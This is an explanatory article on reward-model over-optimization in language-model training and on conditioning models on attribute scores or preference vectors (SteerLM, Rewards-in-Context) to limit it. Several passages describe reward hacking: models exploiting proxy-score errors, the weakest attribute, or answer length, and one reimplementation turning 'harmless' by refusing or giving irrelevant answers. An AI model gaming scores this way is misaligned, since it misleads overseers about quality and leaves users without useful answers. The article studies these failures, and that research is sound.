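# Conditioning language models on several attributes or a preference vector to limit over-optimization of a single reward

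## Why a single reward score gets over-optimized

Attribute conditioning trains one language model to give different kinds of answers on request. Along with the user's prompt, the model receives a short list of numbers that specify, for instance, how helpful and how cautious the answer should be. The main appeal is control, since users want different things. The method may also protect against a known problem with training a model to maximize one quality score, which is that the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

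Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and human judgements cost too much to collect for every response a model produces in training. Developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. The proxy is usually a reward model, a second neural network that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. It is trained on pairs of responses to give a higher number to the one an annotator marked as better.

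Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence in language models. Early in training, a high reward score corresponds to real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards outputs that are rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length dominate the score. Over-optimization is the stage at which raising the score further lowers the quality it was meant to measure.

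### The standard objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training against a reward model. It looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is π's response to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and responses. The reference model π₀ is normally the language model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over π's responses. It measures, in nats, how far π has moved from π₀. At one nat, a typical response is about 2.7 times as likely under π as under π₀. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat.

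*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the exact solution, which in the notation above is π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). This formula shows why variety suffers along with quality. If π₀ produces two responses equally often and the reward model scores one of them one point higher, the higher-scoring response becomes 2.7 times as frequent as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as frequent when β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, only the top-scoring response to each prompt remains, even if the gap in score is an error. Wang and colleagues report the same tendency in image generators, where pure reward maximization narrows the output to a few high-reward patterns.

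### How far the score can be pushed

Researchers had often noticed over-optimization but seldom measured it carefully, because doing so takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

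They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the model writes n responses and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. No training takes place, and the divergence follows from n alone: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so that choosing among 1,000 responses amounts to about 6 nats. The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model, the curves that fitted were

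- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the β in the training objective. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero gain at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), which is better evidence than a fit made after seeing all the data. They doubt that the reinforcement learning form holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

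Larger proxy reward models and more labels delayed the decline in the gold score. In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score at a given divergence was no better with the penalty than without it, though this may depend on the training settings. So the penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point but does not correct the errors in the proxy score.

Those errors are of more than one kind. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. A response with proxy score s then has expected quality

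s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is noise. But expected quality still rises with s, so this kind of noise cannot cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tails of the error distribution determine whether over-optimizing is useless for the true goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

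One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidate answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among a hundred, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 is higher than the sponge's, though few people would consider it the better answer. Results for single questions are erratic, and the clean curves appear only in averages. The gold model is also itself a proxy, and Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and real human intent as the main thing their set-up leaves out.

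The same rise and fall has since appeared in methods such as direct preference optimization, which adjust the language model on preference pairs without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. A parabola in d fits about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for that formula.

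Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Once K passes about log M, further divergence risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed √log M closely (R² of 0.992), though plain log M fit almost as well (0.990). Growth is slow in either case, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles log M and the divergence the rule allows. Collecting more labels for the same single score is therefore an inefficient way to avoid over-optimization.

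### Asking for a score instead of maximizing it

Reward-conditioned training gives the model the reward score as an input instead of training it to maximize the score. Developers score every response in a dataset, add each score to its prompt, and use ordinary supervised learning to train the model to reproduce the response given both. Bad responses stay in the data with their low scores. To get a good answer, the user or developer adds a high score to a new prompt.

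Conditioning on reward came out of work on control problems. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the early version, "upside-down" reinforcement learning, which trains a network to predict the action that earned a given reward, then sets the reward to its maximum. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that treats actions and rewards as a sequence of tokens, made the approach popular. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) applies it to dialogue by dividing the scores into bins, giving each bin a token, and requesting the top bin at test time.

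Maximizing a reward keeps pushing a model toward higher-scoring responses, including ones that the reference model would almost never write. A perfectly trained conditional model, when conditioned on a score in the top 1 per cent for a prompt, produces only the responses in that top 1 per cent, in the same proportions as in the data. Its divergence from the data is therefore log 100, or about 4.6 nats, however long training continues. Best-of-100 sampling has a divergence of about 3.6 nats, so the two methods select with similar strength.

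Conditioning on a reward score still selects on a proxy. The noise formula above gives the expected quality of a response given its proxy score, so it also applies when a user requests that score. If half the variance is noise, requesting a score of 3 yields an expected quality of 1.5. Gao and colleagues did not test conditioned models, but they suggested doing so by measuring the gold score obtained at each requested proxy score.

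A requested score sets a reliable stopping point only if the training data contain similar scores. If the request is far above any score in training, the model has to extrapolate, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) the training objective does not constrain what it does there. Work on control problems has also found that conditioning on very high returns can favour actions that succeeded by luck over actions that are reliably good. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces this to a mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective. In a language model, the reward model's errors would have a similar effect, favouring responses that it scored too high.

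### Two scores, and two kinds of vector

A prompt can specify more than one score. SteerLM, a method that *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses and extends, conditions responses on the values of several attributes, which are separately scored aspects of a response. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the scores of several reward models into the prompt. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the usual pair because they often conflict. For example, the most forthcoming answer to a question about poisons may also be the most dangerous.

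The table shows five invented responses to one prompt, each scored from 0 to 10 on both attributes. The last three columns give the sum of the two scores under different weights, with the weight on helpfulness listed first.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
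| D | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Response E is a poor choice whatever the user prefers, because B beats it on both attributes. The other four responses form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no reward can go up without another going down. Which of the four is best depends on what the user cares about.

A user can express preferences over several rewards in two ways, and the literature tends to call both a "vector". A target vector lists the scores the response should have, such as (5, 7). A weight vector, or preference vector, lists how much each reward counts, with non-negative entries that sum to one. Weights are normally used with scalarization, which combines the rewards into one number. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, the RLHF objective is unchanged except that w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N replaces the single reward r.

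The three weightings in the table select A, B and D in turn, and no possible weighting selects C, although C lies on the front. A target of (5, 7) specifies C directly. However, a target can be unattainable, as (9, 9) is here, whereas every weight vector has a best response. A policy trained to follow a weight vector still maximizes a weighted sum, though a different one for each setting, so only targets provide the stopping point described above.

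### The case for separate scores, and the rival hypothesis

The argument for keeping scores separate is that a single score discards too much information. People want several things from a response, but the evaluator combines them into one score, so very different responses can score the same. Wang and colleagues call this objective compression. In the table, A and E both get 5.5 under equal weights, though A is near the bottom of the scale on harmlessness and E is middling on both attributes. Optimization on the total alone does not favor E over A, so it will drift towards whichever kind of response is easiest to produce. On this view, if developers split the goal into explicit attributes, a high score on one no longer masks a low score on another, and the reward model is less likely to treat a side effect such as length as overall quality. This argument comes from a survey of the field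 and is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how much protection a vector gives.

Splitting the reward into separate attribute scores may not prevent over-optimization, because each score is also a proxy with its own errors. Wang and colleagues hold that models learn to exploit the dimensions on which the evaluator is easier to satisfy than the actual task. Separate scores might therefore make over-optimization easier by letting a model target the weakest attribute, meaning the one whose score can rise with the least real improvement. An attribute can be weak because its score is the noisiest, so that selecting high scores mostly selects errors, or because it is the easiest to satisfy, as when a few stock phrases are enough to raise a politeness score.

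Experiments need to test whether conditioning on a vector limits over-optimization or only moves it to the weakest attribute. This requires a held-out measure, an evaluation that was not among the rewards used in training or conditioning, because the conditioned scores would look good either way. Experiments also need to test whether the model keeps its variety. They should measure within-setting diversity, the variety of responses to one prompt at one fixed vector, because a model that gives one stock answer for each setting will still look varied when the vector changes.

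## Attribute tokens in SteerLM

SteerLM puts the scores a user wants into the prompt as ordinary text, such as "quality:9". Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA proposed it in *SteerLM* as a simpler alternative to RLHF. They argued that RLHF is hard to set up and trains a fixed mix of values into the model, which users cannot adjust afterwards. They did not present SteerLM as a defence against over-optimization. Whether it limits over-optimization depends on how strongly its four training steps select for high scores.

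### Predicting and relabelling the attributes

The first step produces a model that rates responses. Dong and colleagues began with Open Assistant (OASST), a public dataset in which volunteers had rated each response on 13 attributes. They kept seven: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humor and inappropriateness. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the seven numbers as a string:

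`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

They then fine-tuned a language model with 43 billion parameters, the attribute prediction model, to write this string when given a prompt and a response. With x for the prompt, y for the response and v for the string, the loss is

L₁ = −E[ Σₜ log P_θ(vₜ | x, y, v₍<t₎) ]

The sum runs over the tokens of the string, and E is the average over the dataset. The loss is high when the model gives low probability to the correct next token, given the prompt, the response and the part of the string already written. Because the model predicts the attributes in order, the humor score it predicts can depend on its earlier prediction for quality, and a mistake in one score can cause mistakes in later ones.

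In the second step, the prediction model labels all the training data with the most probable value for each attribute. Dong and colleagues could therefore use HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic that has no attribute ratings. The final training set had 48,800 conversations from OASST, 348,600 from HH-RLHF and 910 about the model's own identity, so about seven-eighths of it had no human attribute ratings. They also replaced the human ratings in OASST with predicted ones, because crowd workers misread instructions and vary in strictness, whereas a single prediction model applies the same standard throughout.

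After relabelling, "quality:9" means that the prediction model would give the response a 9, so the label is a proxy like any other reward score. Relabelling also changes the kind of error in the labels. Careless slips by many different raters are largely independent, so they weaken selection without reversing it. A prediction model repeats its mistakes, so if it overrates bulleted lists, for example, it will do so in all 398,000 conversations.

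### Training on the labels, then on the model's own samples

The third step is attribute-conditioned fine-tuning. A fresh copy of the base model learns to write the response, with the attribute string now placed before it:

L₂ = −E[ Σₜ log P_φ(yₜ | v, x, y₍<t₎) ]

This is the first loss with the response and the string swapped, and it amounts to reward-conditioned training with seven scores instead of one.

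The fourth step, bootstrapping, trains the language model on its own output. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of attribute values in the data, kept those with quality at 9, and drew from them at random. They gave the language model each drawn combination with a training prompt and sampled several responses. They then scored these responses with the prediction model and fine-tuned the language model again on the responses and their scores, using the same loss L₂.

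The second round of training labels each response with the scores it received, which may differ from the scores requested. If the prompt requested a 9 and the response received a 6, the response is labeled 6. Bootstrapping is therefore gentler than reinforcement learning, which would lower the probability of that response.

The second round still adds some selection pressure. If the conditional model were perfect, a request for quality 9 would yield only responses that the prediction model scores 9, and training on them would change nothing. But a real model often misses the requested score. Suppose that half of the samples requested at 9 actually receive a 9. The second round then learns the meaning of "quality:9" from that half alone, so each response in it becomes twice as likely, and the model moves by log 2, or about 0.7 nats. That half includes every response that the prediction model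 overrated as a 9. Because a language model wrote these responses, they may also contain faults that were absent from the prediction model's human-rated training data, and no second judge checks them. The pressure from one round is mild, and it fades as the share of samples that receive the requested score approaches 100 per cent, but the overrated responses remain in the training data.

### The Vicuna result

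Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on the Vicuna benchmark, 80 prompts ranging from general knowledge to role-play and coding. GPT-4 scored a response from each of two models from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the scores over both orders of the responses to cancel any preference GPT-4 had for the first or second position. SteerLM 43B scored 655.75 in total against 629.25 for ChatGPT-3.5, a lead of about a third of a point per prompt.

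For this run they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and the other five attributes to 0. Seven attributes with ten levels each allow ten million target vectors, and the benchmark result covers only one of them, with every attribute at its highest or lowest level. The result therefore gives only the last point of the curve that Gao and colleagues had proposed to measure, and cannot show whether quality peaks at a lower requested level.

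Human judges agreed with GPT-4 about the winner. Twelve volunteers ranked responses from three models without knowing which model wrote each one. SteerLM had an expected win rate of 59 per cent against ChatGPT-3.5, though the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlapped. SteerLM's responses were 60 per cent longer on average (1,906 characters against 1,193), and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers with many different words. They suggest that this bias had a minor effect, because SteerLM's lead was only slightly smaller in the human ranking. But human readers can favour length too, and none of the seven attributes controls it.

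The ablations add one ingredient at a time, so each figure includes everything above it.

| Training set-up | Score as % of ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| OASST without attribute labels | 79.7 |
| + human attribute labels | 96.2 |
| + fine-tuning on the 3,400 top-rated responses | 98.1 |
| + labels from the prediction model | 102.7 |
| + HH-RLHF and identity data | 103.7 |
| + bootstrapping | 104.2 |

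Labelling the responses accounts for most of the improvement. Switching from human to predicted labels gained another 4.6 points, so at this level of selection the benefit of a consistent standard outweighed any harm from consistent errors. Bootstrapping, the step with the most selection pressure, gained 0.5 points. Scores for identical responses varied by ±0.2 when judged repeatedly, not counting variation between training runs. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) later dropped bootstrapping because it gave "minimal gains".

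### Requested and delivered attributes

When asked for toxicity 9, a model trained this way can produce something much milder. To measure this, Dong and colleagues took 100 prompts from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful output and scored the responses with Google's toxicity classifier, the Perspective API, as a held-out measure. Average toxicity rose with each increase in the requested value, from 0.063 at 0 to 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9, but the total increase across the scale was only about 0.04. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.066 on the same measure.

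The humor test used only two prompts, so it is better read as a demonstration. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humor set to 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings. At 6 it added a quip about brushing one's teeth, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!"

HelpSteer gave SteerLM attributes more closely tied to what makes an answer useful. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The separate verbosity rating was meant to keep models from treating length as quality. Wang and colleagues combined these five attributes with quality, humor, toxicity and creativity from OASST and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on OASST responses with the new labels. Requesting higher verbosity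 increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Requesting higher complexity raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1.

They also retrained the model with one attribute missing at a time. Leaving out any attribute worsened the metric chosen to measure it, and they concluded that SteerLM can use each attribute effectively. The results support this for complexity and verbosity. Among the models with one HelpSteer attribute missing, the one without complexity labels wrote at the lowest reading level, and the one without verbosity labels wrote the shortest responses. The evidence for correctness is less clear. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods, the score fell from 0.561 to 0.547 without the correctness labels, but to 0.522 without the verbosity labels. Removing verbosity also hurt the coherence metric more than removing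 coherence did. In these single runs, the complexity and verbosity labels had more distinct effects than the correctness labels.

One ablation supports keeping scores separate. Without correctness labels, the model's writing became more complex (grade 9.0, up from 8.7) but less truthful, and its score for general helpfulness fell from 7.54 to 6.92 out of 10. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can learn to sound sophisticated without being right, and they cite this result as a reason to train explicitly for factual accuracy.

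### Training towards the requested attributes: SteerLM 2.0

Responses fall short of the requested attributes because the original loss trains the model to reproduce each response in the data, given that response's label. Training never generates a response for a requested vector, scores it, and corrects the difference. Bootstrapping scores the model's responses, but only uses the scores to relabel them. *HelpSteer2* therefore introduces SteerLM 2.0, which estimates how a correctly conditioned model would respond and trains the model to match.

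Write a for the requested attributes. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / P(a | x)

P(y | x) is an ordinary fine-tuned model that receives no attributes. P(a | x, y) is the probability that the reward model gives response y the scores in a. P(a | x) is the probability that an ordinary response to the prompt gets those scores, so it is the same for every y. The ideal model therefore reweights each ordinary response by how well its scores match the request.

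Requesting a combination of scores limits how far the model can move, just as requesting the top 1 per cent of scores does. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no response can become more than 1/P(a | x) times as frequent as it was. The limit is too high to be useful when ordinary responses almost never earn the requested combination.

The reward model outputs a single number per attribute, so SteerLM 2.0 has to turn that number into a probability for each possible score. It rescales the output to a value r between 0 and 1 and uses a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). The probability of a score is the share of the distribution that falls in that score's interval. For an output of 3 on the 0-to-4 scale, the standard deviation is about a third of a point. The value 24 matches the spread in the training data, but it is the same for every response, so a response that the reward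 model has no basis for judging gets the same spread as a familiar one with the same output.

The training objective is to minimize the KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one, averaged over prompts and requests:

min over θ of E[ KL( P(y | a, x) ‖ Q_θ(y | a, x) ) ]

Nobody can sample from the ideal model directly, so the method draws ten responses per prompt from the original SteerLM model, Q′, and weights them. Response yᵢ gets the weight

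wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

Dividing by the sum over the ten responses gives the share that each should have. The same calculation with Q_θ(yᵢ | a, x) in the numerator gives the share it has now. Each update raises the probability of responses whose current share is too low and lowers it for the others. If two responses are equally likely under both P(y | x) and Q′, and the reward model gives them a 60 and a 20 per cent chance of matching the request, training makes the first three times as likely as the second and then stops. Training to maximize the chance of a match would continue until the second had almost no probability.

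SteerLM 2.0 thus has the stopping point that the original method only approximates, but the scores it matches still come from the reward model. Where the reward model is wrong, a model that follows the requested scores more closely will reproduce more of the error. The original method may have accidentally limited this by following them less closely.

*HelpSteer2* notes that training should in theory sample many attribute combinations, but the experiments used only one target vector, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, the original SteerLM scored 8.17, while SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.24 after one round and 8.28 after two. The researchers also used MT Bench when choosing which checkpoint to keep. The three other benchmarks showed no improvement. TruthfulQA stayed at about 0.59, and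 AlpacaEval and Arena Hard fell slightly, within the margin of error. These results are weak evidence that SteerLM 2.0 gives better answers, and the benchmarks do not measure whether the responses have the requested attributes.

The same experiments allow a rough comparison with direct maximization, because the researchers also used the reward model to train a model with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on a fixed weighted sum of three attributes. The TruthfulQA score fell from 0.603 to 0.563 after PPO, while SteerLM 2.0 finished at 0.591. The drop may be over-optimization, and the conditioned model avoided most of it. However, the PPO run used different prompts, and *HelpSteer2* suggests that the drop may have come from having too few multiple-choice questions among them. Direct preference optimization, which also does not condition on attributes, raised the score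 to 0.633.

### Comparisons by other groups

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) compares a reimplemented SteerLM with the paper's own method, ALT, which conditions on phrases instead of numbers. The model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, had to give helpful and harmless answers in dialogue. GPT-3.5 sorted each response into one of four categories. ALT received the category in words, such as "Harmless and very helpful", while SteerLM received that same category as "harmful:0,helpful:2".

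ALT produced more and more responses in the best category. The SteerLM version did not improve on its starting point in either of the two helpful categories. It became less harmful, but by refusing questions or giving irrelevant answers. When a user asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, it repeated three times that the sister "is not actually a person who is living in the world". Its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, also became very high, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues read this as drift from the starting model. High perplexity alone does not prove that the writing is bad, since the responses that annotators had preferred in the dataset scored about 190, but together with the irrelevant answers it suggests that the model deteriorated during training.

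The model seems to have exploited the attribute that was easiest to satisfy, since a response can be harmless without being useful. But the set-up differed from the original in ways that made drift more likely. Dong and colleagues trained mainly on existing datasets, with one optional round of bootstrapping at the end. Here the model trained only on its own samples for 20 rounds, and the best category was requested from the second round on. There was no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. GPT-3.5 replaced the trained prediction model, and the base model was about a fifteenth of the size.

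ALT went through the same 20 rounds without a KL penalty and stayed close to its starting point. Each phrase corresponded to exactly one string, so both methods had the same information about every response, and the separate scores alone cannot explain the failure. A plausible explanation is that a small model has already learned roughly what "very helpful" means but must learn "helpful:2" from scratch, so its early samples at the top setting are poor and later rounds build on them.

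Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Steerable by Design*, that words worked better than numbered labels. They mainly study a 3-billion-parameter model that they trained from the start with a separate input channel for steering. As one baseline, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on conversations that opened with a SteerLM-style list of up to four attributes, each with a level. These attributes are topics and concepts, so the experiment tests how to give attributes to a model and has no bearing on over-optimization of a quality score. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on how clearly it reflected the requested concept.

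The SteerLM-style model averaged 1.13, compared with 0.45 for prompting Pythia without this extra training, so training on attribute lists makes requests much more effective. The new model reached 1.31, and Pythia fine-tuned on the same conversations with the request written as an instruction reached 1.61. Castillo and colleagues point out that this last model had an advantage because its instructions took the same form in training and testing. For the SteerLM-style model, an automatic procedure first had to translate each concept into the four closest attributes on a fixed list, which may explain part of the shortfall. Steering also weakened more in the SteerLM-style model than in the new model when an adversary added text to the prompt to cancel the request.

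## Target scores in the prompt: Rewards-in-Context

SteerLM leaves the choice of target vector to the user, and its main tests used only one. With Rewards-in-Context (RiC), the user instead says how much each reward matters, and a formula turns those weights into target scores for the prompt. Yang and colleagues designed RiC to cover the whole Pareto front with one model and no reinforcement learning. Any protection against over-optimization would be a by-product and would depend largely on how high the formula sets the targets.

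### Training the model to follow scores

Training starts offline, with an existing dataset of prompts and responses. N reward models score every response, and Yang and colleagues rescale each reward to mean zero and standard deviation one. They write the scores into the prompt to one decimal place, each after a marker that identifies its reward, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the response. The loss is SteerLM's conditional loss, with reward-model scores in place of the attribute string. Yang and colleagues argue that SteerLM's whole-number scale may keep a model from extrapolating to higher rewards. They count extrapolation among RiC's strengths, but over-optimization is also most likely when a model extrapolates.

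Few responses in the dataset score high on two rewards at once, so the model generates more of them in an online stage. Yang and colleagues sample 20,000 training prompts and give each one target scores, with the maximum for every reward except one, which gets a random value. The model responds to each prompt, and the reward models score the responses. As in SteerLM's bootstrapping, each response enters the training set labeled with the scores it received rather than its target scores.

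A filter called multi-objective rejection sampling then drops each response that scores at or below a threshold on every reward. The default threshold is the 0.7 quantile, the score that 70 per cent of responses do not exceed. With two independent rewards, the filter drops 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of responses and keeps 51 per cent, a shift of about 0.7 nats. With ten independent rewards, it would keep 97 per cent. A response in the top 5 per cent for harmlessness and the bottom 5 per cent for helpfulness passes. So does a response that one reward model has badly overrated, even if the other reward models give it low scores.

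The model then trains for another 4,000 steps on the surviving responses, mixed with half as many from the original dataset. Yang and colleagues ran this stage twice for two of their reward pairs and skipped it for the others.

### Turning weights into targets

At inference the user gives a weight vector w, and RiC needs a target Rᵢ for each reward. Write zᵢ for the target's position in the reward's range, from 0 at the minimum to 1 at the maximum:

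Rᵢ = minᵢ + zᵢ · (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The simplest rule is linear, with zᵢ = wᵢ. Yang and colleagues instead derive the positions from an optimization problem:

maximize Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ subject to (Σᵢ zᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

A reward with a larger weight must also get at least as high a position. The constraint stands for the conflict between rewards, since raising one z forces the others down, and p sets how strong the conflict is. For p = 2 the solution is

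zᵢ = wᵢ / √(Σⱼ wⱼ²)

As p grows the constraint loosens until, at p = ∞, every z can equal 1 at once. The best target is then the maximum on every reward, whatever the weights are. To make the targets depend on the weights again, Yang and colleagues add scaling factors by hand. The result is their default rule:

zᵢ = 1 if wᵢ ≥ 1/N, and zᵢ = N · wᵢ otherwise

The table shows this calculation for two rewards. Yang and colleagues set the ends of each range at about −4 and +4, the extremes of 50,000 draws from a normal distribution, so that a few outliers in the dataset cannot determine the targets.

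| Rule | Weights 0.7 / 0.3, position in range | The same as standardized scores | Equal weights, standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | 100% / 60% | +4.0 / +0.8 | +4.0 / +4.0 |
| p = 2 | 92% / 39% | +3.4 / −0.8 | +1.7 / +1.7 |
| linear | 70% / 30% | +1.6 / −1.6 | 0 / 0 |

At equal weights, the linear rule sets only average targets for both rewards, which helps explain why it performed worst in the paper's tests.

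The derivation relies on two assumptions about the model. In the full problem, z is the score that the model delivers, and a separate function relates it to the score requested in the prompt. Yang and colleagues had evidence that delivered scores tend to rise with requested ones, but they assume that the relation is linear over the whole range, so that requesting the maximum yields the maximum. They also assume that each delivered score depends only on its own request, so that asking for more harmlessness leaves helpfulness unchanged. Any conflict between rewards must therefore come from the constraint, whose shape they chose rather than estimated from data. The problem also doesn't represent the gap between a score and real quality.

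In a weighted sum, a weight of zero means that the reward does not matter, but all three rules convert it into a target of the lowest score in the range. With full weight on harmlessness, the prompt sets target scores of +4 for harmlessness and −4 for helpfulness. In one published example at this setting, a user asks for help with a fake identity, and the model replies "What do you mean? Can you explain more?" Such replies are weak evidence that the model is exploiting the harmlessness score, which is easy to satisfy by saying nothing useful, because the prompt also requested an unhelpful answer.

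The default rule also loses much of the protection that targets could offer. At least one weight is always 1/N or more, so at least one target is always at the top of its range. In the earlier example of five responses, no weights would lead to a request for (5, 7), the point that a target vector could reach and a weight vector could not. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *ParetoHqD* that, with two rewards, raising one weight from 0.5 to 1 leaves that reward's target unchanged and only lowers the other target. When they ran RiC on Reddit summaries, its results covered the front poorly.

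Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, doubt that users can express what they want as weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. Their method maximizes one preference and keeps the others above a minimum. They point out that maximizing requires only the right order of responses, whereas enforcing a minimum depends on the estimated values, so they apply the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate. A target score also depends on the estimated values, but Yang and colleagues make no similar allowance for error.

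### The fronts and their cost

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on two tasks. For dialogue, they used the 160,000 prompts and responses of HH-RLHF, with public reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. For summaries of 14,900 Reddit posts, they used two reward models of human preference and one that scores whether a summary is faithful to the post. They compared RiC with MORLHF, which trains a separate model by reinforcement learning for each weight vector, and Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per reward and averages their parameters. They tested each method on 2,000 prompts at several weightings and plotted the average scores to get its front.

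RiC's front was better than both baselines' fronts on the four pairs of rewards. Its advantage on the summaries may have little to do with conditioning. The original Llama-2 model scored well on faithfulness, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered that score. RiC started from the original model, while both baselines started from the fine-tuned one. Yang and colleagues suggest that RiC did better because it kept the original model's strengths. The baselines also used a KL penalty in training, unlike RiC. The fronts show only scores, not how far each method had to move the model to reach them.

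RiC used much less computation than MORLHF or Rewarded Soups. With two rewards and five weightings, MORLHF took 1,477 GPU hours and Rewarded Soups took 623. RiC took 54 hours without the online stage, 104 with one round of it and 153 with two. MORLHF needs another training run for each additional weighting, whereas a trained RiC model works with any weighting.

Offline training alone produced a considerable front, and each online round improved it. Most of that gain came from fine-tuning on the model's own responses. Filtering those responses helped only slightly more, which is unsurprising because the filter keeps about half of them. Mixing in original data made no significant difference. Among models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones generally did better.

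The p = 2 and p = ∞ mapping rules gave very similar fronts, and both beat the linear rule. Yet at equal weights, the p = 2 rule sets targets of +1.7 on both rewards, while the p = ∞ rule sets targets of +4. If delivered scores had followed the targets, the p = ∞ front would have been much further out. Most likely, responses hardly change once the target passes a certain level. This would contradict the straight-line assumption, but it would also limit over-optimization, because a user could not push the scores up by typing larger numbers.

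Yang and colleagues conditioned a language model on scores from two general reward models that were trained on very similar data and whose scores had a correlation of 0.60. In a second test, they used the length and reading level of summaries, which had a correlation of 0.35. Neither test produced a clear Pareto front. A short front is partly expected because correlated rewards conflict less, but Yang and colleagues suspect that the model responded mainly to one reward and ignored the other. A developer who adds a second helpfulness reward model to catch the first one's mistakes could have the same problem.

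### Checks beyond the reward models

The same reward models labeled the training data and scored these fronts. The fronts therefore show that users can steer the scores and that RiC reaches higher scores than the baselines, but not whether quality also improved. Yang and colleagues' appendices add more comparisons scored by reward models and some sample responses, but no human ratings or held-out measure.

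A later paper, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024), compares a new method with RiC but has the same limitation, as it also uses public reward models to judge the outputs. The new method was clearly better than RiC in one of three set-ups on harmlessness and helpfulness, and better in all three on harmlessness and humor.

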